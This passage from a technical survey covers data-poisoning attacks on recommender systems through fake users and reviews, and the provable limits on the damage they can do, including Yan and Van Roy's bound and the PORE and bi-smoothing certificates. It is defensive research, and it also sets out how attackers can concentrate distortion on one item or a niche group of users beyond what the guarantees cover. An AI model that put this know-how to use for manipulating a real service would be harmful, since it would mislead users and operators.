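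A more direct test would be to delete ratings at random from one dataset, keeping the same users and items, and repeat the attack at each density. This would also shorten users' histories, but it would remove most other differences between the samples.

The samples were also small, with at most 2,500 users and 2,500 items, so a 1% budget meant at most 25 fake accounts. A formula fitted to these samples may not hold for a service with millions of users.

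These regressions also predict only how well an attack promotes an item. Anelli and colleagues came closer to an untargeted goal by studying how the size and density of the data affect the accuracy a model loses when its embeddings change. However, they changed the embeddings directly, and fake users may not have the same effect.

### A simulation of scarce reviews

Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, varied the amount of honest data directly. They simulated a site with 50 items, each with a true quality hidden from users. Every item started with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews. Users then arrived one by one and chose an item to review, favoring items with high average ratings. The probability of choosing item $i$ was proportional to $e^{\beta a_i}$, where $a_i$ is its displayed average and $\beta$ determines how strongly this average influences the choice.

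A single attacker submitted two ratings, five stars for the worst item and one star for the best. Suppose the worst item's honest reviews average two stars and $\beta$ is 2.5. The table shows the immediate effect of the five-star rating, and its last column gives the factor by which the item's chance of being chosen rises relative to any item the attacker did not rate.

| Honest reviews | Average after the fake rating | Relative chance of being chosen |
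|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | × 12.2 |
| 5 | 2.50 | × 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.27 | × 2.0 |

The attack increased overall error most when items started with no reviews. The increase was much smaller with two reviews per item and close to negligible with ten. The attack was better at raising the worst item than at lowering the best one.

The attack did less harm when some users preferred items with low average ratings, because their reviews interrupted the cycle in which a high average attracts attention. Most of this reduction in harm appeared once these users made up 10% of arrivals.

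Fujisaki and Yang also report that an attacker who rated many items, raising bad ones and lowering good ones, did less damage than one who rated only two. They explain that the broad attack reduces the differences between items, so the preference for high averages has less to amplify. They do not show the figures for this comparison. If it holds more generally, an attacker who wants to harm a whole service may do more damage by targeting a few items.

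The runs differed only in the number of early reviews, so the scarcity of early reviews caused the greater damage within the simulation. It may not have the same effect on a real service. The simulated site showed everyone the same averages, while a collaborative recommender also uses the similarities between users and items. The simulation also had only one attacker, who acted early.

The result agrees with the earlier calculation for matrix factorization, in which a fake rating moved an item with few ratings much further than one with many. But a large change in an item's score may not change anyone's recommendation list. Tang and colleagues suggest that rarely visited places are hard to promote because their embeddings are further from most users' embeddings. Scarce data is therefore a better warning sign of errors about new items than of a drop in average NDCG.

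### What an operator could compute before an attack

An operator already has the data for all these estimates.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | Harm linked to it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's training loss relative to the average | Record it at several points in training | Promoted items on the user's list |
| Each user's accuracy on hidden interactions | Test the model as usual | Unstable lists |
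| Density and number of users per item | Count users, items and ratings | Promotion by hand-made attacks |
| Number of reviews per item | Count them, especially for new items | Wrong average ratings |

An item's review count can understate its exposure because the operator does not know which reviews are honest. If an attacker has already added ten fake reviews to a new item, it will look well protected. Fujisaki and Yang suggest giving an item's average rating less weight until it has a minimum number of honest reviews, which would require the operator to screen the reviews first.

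To test whether any of these quantities predicts damage from an untargeted attack, the operator could rank users or items by it on clean data, attack a copy of the system, and compare the loss of NDCG in the highest and lowest fifths. The quantity would be useful if the same group lost more under several different attacks, and if the gap between the groups was larger than the gap caused by retraining alone with a new random seed.

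## Proving a limit on the damage

A proof can set an upper bound on the damage from any attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing an attack gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. If a proof guarantees a precision of at least 0.05, and the strongest tested attack lowers precision to 0.18, the worst possible attack within that budget leaves precision between 0.05 and 0.18.

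### A bound for linear recommenders

Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit for a class of recommenders they call linear. A linear recommender learns a probability for every complete set of ratings that a person could give. When it trains on honest and fake profiles together, these probabilities are a weighted average of what it would learn from each group alone:

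$$P_{\text{mixed}}(x) = (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}}(x) + r\,P_{\text{fake}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is a complete set of ratings and $r$ is the share of profiles that manipulators created. Now suppose that a genuine user rates $n$ products one after another, and the recommender predicts each rating before the user gives it. The bound is

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion is the average gap between the recommender's predictions with and without the fake profiles. Yan and Van Roy measure each gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the fake profiles lower the predicted chance that a user will like a film from 80% to 70%, the divergence is about 0.026.

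A second version of the bound uses the root-mean-square change in the predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{RMS distortion} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

With 10% fake profiles, $\ln(1/0.9)$ is 0.105. Dividing by 44, twice the 22 rated products, gives 0.0024, and the square root is about 0.049. On a scale from one to five stars, which has a range of four, that is about 0.2 stars. If users only like or dislike products, the average chance of a correct prediction falls by no more than 0.049, for example from 80% to about 75%.

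The more fake profiles there are, the more ratings a user must give to keep the limit equally low.

| Share of fake profiles | Ratings needed for an RMS distortion of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 45 |
| 50% | 139 |

The bound does not depend on the size of the catalogue or the attacker's method. It holds even if the manipulators work together and know every honest rating.

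### How a user's own ratings outweigh false data

A linear recommender gives more weight to the profiles that predict the user's ratings well. Suppose that honest profiles start with 90% of the weight and fake ones with 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. If the user then gives a film a rating to which the honest profiles assigned a probability of 0.8 and the fake ones 0.4, the odds double to 18 to 1. After five such ratings they are 288 to 1, and the fake profiles have only about 0.3% of the weight. Fake profiles keep their weight if they predict the user's ratings as well as the honest ones, but they do no harm as long as their predictions agree with those of the honest profiles.

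The proof turns this into a limit in three steps:

1. The mixed probabilities always include $(1-r)$ times the honest ones. For any set of ratings, the honest probability is therefore at most $1/(1-r)$ times the mixed one.
2. The divergence between the honest and the mixed probabilities is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$.
3. This total divergence equals the sum of the expected divergences of the successive predictions. The first $n$ predictions together cannot exceed it, and their average cannot exceed one $n$th of it.

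In effect, the attacker has a fixed amount of distortion to spend on each user, on average, however many products the user rates.

### Harm that the average can hide

An attacker can concentrate all the error that the limit allows on one product. With 10% fake profiles and 22 ratings, the limit is 0.049, but one prediction can still be wrong by 0.23, or almost a full star, if the other 21 do not change. Yan and Van Roy state that they offer no guarantee for any individual product.

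The bound also averages over users. Suppose 1% of honest profiles belong to fans of silent films, and all the fake profiles copy the fans' ratings of 21 films and reverse their rating of the next one. Among the profiles that match a fan's first 21 ratings, the fakes outnumber the honest ones by about 11 to 1. The recommender's prediction for the next film can then be wrong by more than 3.5 stars for every fan, while the overall average error stays within the bound.

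This example also casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that a service could keep 75% of its predictions correct by asking new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. The bound applies to the average over all 22 predictions, including the early ones that nobody would see. In the example, the RMS distortion of the twenty-second prediction alone is about 0.09 across all users, almost twice the supposed limit.

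The proof also assumes hypothetical users, whose ratings follow the probabilities that the recommender learned from honest data. If those probabilities were already wrong for real users, the actual distortion could be larger than the bound.

### Why nearest-neighbour methods lack this protection

Yan and Van Roy use an artificial example to show that a nearest-neighbour recommender can stay distorted no matter how many ratings a user gives. The products come in pairs, and every honest user likes the first product in each pair and dislikes the second. Each honest user has rated a different selection of pairs. The attacker makes a fake copy of each honest profile and fills in the copy's unrated pairs with reversed ratings.

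When the recommender predicts a user's rating for the first product in a new pair, three equally large groups of profiles match the user's history best:

| Group | Rating of the new product |
|---|---|
| Honest users who rated it | Like |
| Fake copies of those users | Like |
| Fake copies of honest users who had not rated it | Dislike |

The prediction is therefore 2/3 instead of 1, because honest users who skipped the product don't count toward it but their fake copies do. Further ratings from the user shrink all three groups by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same and the RMS distortion remains 0.24. For a linear recommender with the same 50% share of fake profiles, the distortion would be at most 0.13 after 22 ratings and 0.06 after 100. Another nearest-neighbour method might handle this example well, but Yan and Van Roy point out that it would be hard to know whether it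 handled every other case.

Yan and Van Roy also tested real Netflix ratings, using those of 4,000 users as honest training data and those of 1,000 others for the test. They added enough fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data, each giving the highest rating to the same 250 of the 500 films. The damage to the linear recommender always stayed below the bound, while the damage to the nearest-neighbour method went far above it. The nearest-neighbour method was also the least accurate of the three methods tested once users had given many ratings, so greater robustness did not mean lower accuracy here. However, they describe the accuracy of all three as reasonable but not competitive with Netflix's own system.

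The bound's main drawback is that it covers few recommenders. It applies to linear ones, which are exactly those that use kernel density estimation. They compare the user with every stored profile and weight each profile by how well it explains the user's ratings. Matrix factorization, BPR and graph models are not linear in this sense. Yan and Van Roy extend the bound to recommenders that become linear as the data grow, such as the naive Bayes method they tested, but this version assumes that manipulators draw their profiles independently from a fixed distribution. An attacker who plans all the fake profiles together could violate that assumption.

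### Letting many recommenders vote

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to guarantee a limit on the damage for any recommendation algorithm. The method draws many random samples of users and trains a separate recommender on each. Each recommender selects items for the users in its sample, and every user gets the items selected for them most often. A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose samples contain it.

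In Jia and colleagues' own small example, a service has four genuine users and one fake one. When a single recommender trains on everyone, the fake user changes User 3's recommendation from Item 1 to Item 2. With samples of two users, the votes are as follows:

| Sample | Vote for User 3 |
|---|---|
| Users 1 and 3 | Item 1 |
| Users 2 and 3 | Item 1 |
| Users 2 and 4 | None, because User 3 is not in the sample |
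| User 3 and the fake user | Item 2 |

Item 1 wins by two votes to one, so the fake user has no effect on the result.

The size of the samples matters a great deal. With $g$ genuine users, $e$ fake users and samples of $s$ users, the share of samples without any fake user is

$$\binom{g}{s} \Big/ \binom{g+e}{s}$$

With 1,000 genuine users and 10 fake ones, about 35% of samples of 100 users contain no fakes, compared with 82% of samples of 20. Smaller samples are therefore safer, but a recommender trained on only 20 users may not recommend well. Each user also appears in fewer samples, so with samples of 20, a genuine user gets votes from only about 2% of the recommenders.

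### Certified intersection size

PORE's guarantee is a number for each user, the certified intersection size $c$. It is the number of items on the user's list that provably belong to a chosen set $I_u$ under any attack with at most $e$ fake users:

$$\min_{\text{attacks}} \; |I_u \cap T_u| \;\ge\; c$$

where $T_u$ is the user's top-k list under attack. If $I_u$ is the list that the user would get without an attack, $c$ counts the recommendations that no attack can remove. If $I_u$ contains the user's hidden test items, dividing $c$ by $k$ gives the certified precision. A certified intersection size of 2 on a top-10 list means a precision of at least 0.2.

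The proof is easiest to follow when each recommender votes for one item per user, which is PORE's default:

1. Fake users create new samples but leave the old ones unchanged. All the votes from samples without fakes still count.
2. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every vote from the samples that contain fakes.
3. If fewer than $c$ items from $I_u$ remain on the list, at least $k-c+1$ other items must have entered it. Each of these needs at least as many votes as the $c$th strongest item in $I_u$.
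4. If the attacker does not have enough votes to achieve this, at least $c$ items must remain.

In the example with 1,000 genuine and 10 fake users, the samples that include a particular genuine user can be split into those with no fake users and those with at least one. For every 100 samples with none, there are about 21 with at least one when each sample contains 20 users, and 182 when each contains 100.

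Suppose the user's only relevant item gets 45 of the 100 clean votes, its strongest rival gets 20, and other items get the remaining 35. If the list has only one place, the attacker needs to give the rival at least 25 more votes. This is impossible with 21 votes and easy with 182, so only the smaller samples protect the item.

The larger samples also guarantee that the relevant item stays on a top-10 list. To push it off, the attacker needs ten other items with at least 45 votes each, or 450 in total. These items have at most 55 clean votes between them, and the attacker can add only 182, which makes at most 237. The certified intersection size is therefore 1.

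PORE improves on bagging, an earlier method that certifies classifiers by the same kind of vote, mainly by counting the votes that several rivals need together. Jia and colleagues adapted bagging to recommenders by checking each item separately, but a single fake user was enough to reduce that version's certified scores to zero on MovieLens-10M.

Nobody can train a recommender on every possible sample, so PORE trains recommenders on a large number of randomly selected samples and estimates the vote shares from them. It uses cautious estimates, low for the items in $I_u$ and high for all others. Because the vote shares are estimated, the guarantee is not absolute. In the experiments, the chance that the certified size was wrong for even one user was at most 0.1%.

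### Accuracy with and without fake users

Without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. Jia and colleagues tested it with an item-based method and with BPR. The table shows precision@10.

| Method | MovieLens-100K, ordinary | MovieLens-100K, PORE | MovieLens-1M, ordinary | MovieLens-1M, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.363 |

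These results come from samples of 300 users on the smaller dataset and 1,000 on the larger one. For the guarantees, Jia and colleagues normally used samples of 200 and 500. They report that sample size made little difference to accuracy when there was no attack.

The guarantees weaken quickly as fake users are added. Larger samples gave better guarantees against very few fake users, but those guarantees fell faster. Jia and colleagues publish these results only as curves. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for MovieLens-100K, which has 943 genuine users, and compares PORE with its own method.

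| Fake users | Certified precision@10, PORE | Certified precision@10, Lai and colleagues | Certified recall@10, PORE | Certified recall@10, Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Precision without fake users is lower here than in the previous table, probably because Lai and colleagues held out 15% of each user's ratings for testing instead of 25%, which left fewer relevant items to find.

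Three fake users, or 0.3% of the number of genuine users, reduce PORE's guaranteed precision by 72%. With ten (about 1%), PORE guarantees an average of only 0.15 relevant items per top-10 list, or about one item for every seven users. Many of the attacks that researchers test use about this proportion of fake users.

### The cost of training

Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders for most of the PORE experiments. On MovieLens-1M, each recommender used 500 of the 6,040 users, so together they processed about 8,300 times as much data as one recommender trained on all the users. On MovieLens-100K, the ratio was about 21,000. For MovieLens-10M, the researchers trained only 1,000 because each one took longer.

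The recommenders can train in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations. Training many mainly makes the estimates of the vote shares more precise, which raises the guarantees. An operator could use a small set for everyday recommendations and occasionally train the full set as an audit, but the smaller set would have weaker guarantees. A service that retrains every day would also have to repeat the audit to keep its guarantee current.

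### Limiting the ratings of each fake user

PORE allows each fake user to rate the entire catalogue, which would make the account easy to detect. Lai and colleagues assume that each fake user can give at most $\tau$ ratings. Their method deletes users at random, as PORE's sampling does, and also deletes single ratings. If it deletes each user with probability $p_n$ and each remaining rating with probability $p_e$, the chance that nothing remains from $\rho$ fake users is

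$$\big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\,\tau}\big)^{\rho}$$

With both probabilities at 0.8 and five fake users, this chance is 82% if each fake user gives one rating, 37% if each gives ten, and 33% if the number of ratings is unlimited. Deleting single ratings therefore helps much less when each fake user can give ten ratings than when each can give only one. Lai and colleagues used the limit of ten for the figures in the table.

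Ten ratings per fake user is also a very low limit for this dataset, where genuine users gave 106 ratings on average. A fake user with 50 ratings would look ordinary, but the guarantee would not cover it. Lai and colleagues' method therefore scores higher at least partly because it assumes a weaker attacker.

### What a low certificate means

A certified precision close to zero means only that the proof cannot rule out an attack that reduces precision to zero. PORE's proof assumes that a single fake user among a recommender's 200 users gives the attacker complete control of its vote. In practice, the recommender would probably still suggest the same item in most cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that a proof that accounts for how a particular algorithm works could give better guarantees.

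The worst case that a certificate allows may be far worse than anything an attacker can achieve. On MovieLens-100K, the attacks that Cheng and colleagues tested barely raised a neural recommender's error, even with far more fake users than the certificates covered. However, those tests used a different model and metric, and a better attack might do much more damage.

A certificate can also be low because there were too few samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that, for certificates based on a fixed number of random samples, reducing the risk of wrongly declaring a model robust increases the risk of wrongly declaring it not robust. PORE keeps the first risk very low for all users and items at once, which on MovieLens-100K means about 1.6 million estimates. If 4% of all recommenders vote for an item, PORE's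 lower bound on that share is about 3.6% when it samples 100,000 recommenders, but only about 1.3% when it samples 1,000. The certificate may therefore be much lower with the smaller sample, even though the item is equally safe.

### Attacks outside the budget

A certificate for ten fake users gives no guarantee against eleven. The proof does not establish how many fake accounts an attacker could create, so the operator has to decide that separately. PORE also computes its guarantee from clean data. If fake users are already present, the operator may certify recommendations that an attacker has shaped.

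The guarantee covers only attacks that add users, not those that change genuine users' histories or rewrite item descriptions. It also doesn't limit how many people see an item that an attacker promotes, a problem Jia and colleagues leave for future work.

Guarantees are also harder to obtain on large platforms, because they depend on the number of fake accounts as well as their share. Suppose Kuaishou, which has 400 million daily users, wanted a guarantee against the 17,000 accounts used in the 2025 attack. For half of PORE's samples to contain none of those accounts, each sample could include only about 16,000 people. A given user would then appear in about four of 100,000 samples, far too few for a meaningful vote. Recommenders that can serve people outside their training sample might avoid this problem, but PORE's proof does not use their votes.

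Yan and Van Roy mention an earlier approach that limits the distortion from any finite number of manipulators. In this approach, users gain influence only when later evidence of a product's quality confirms their ratings. It would work better for products whose quality everyone can agree on than for films or music, where tastes differ.

### Newer certificates

No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on these guarantees for recommendation lists. Newer work on certificates concerns machine learning in general. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* covers untargeted and targeted poisoning, and its method needs no change to the model or its training. During training, the method computes a range that contains every update an attacker within the budget could cause. This avoids training thousands of models, but the range also includes updates that no attacker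 could produce, so the guarantee may be too pessimistic. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes to a model's inputs as well as to its training data.

For evasion attacks, the usual method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most frequent answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, gives the distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer:

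$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate of how often the most frequent answer appears, $p_2$ is a cautious high estimate for the second most frequent, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.1, the distance is 0.32. An attack that shifts each of an embedding's 100 numbers by 0.05 moves it a distance of 0.5, so this certificate would not cover it. The certificate also would not cover false clicks in the training data, because they change the model itself.
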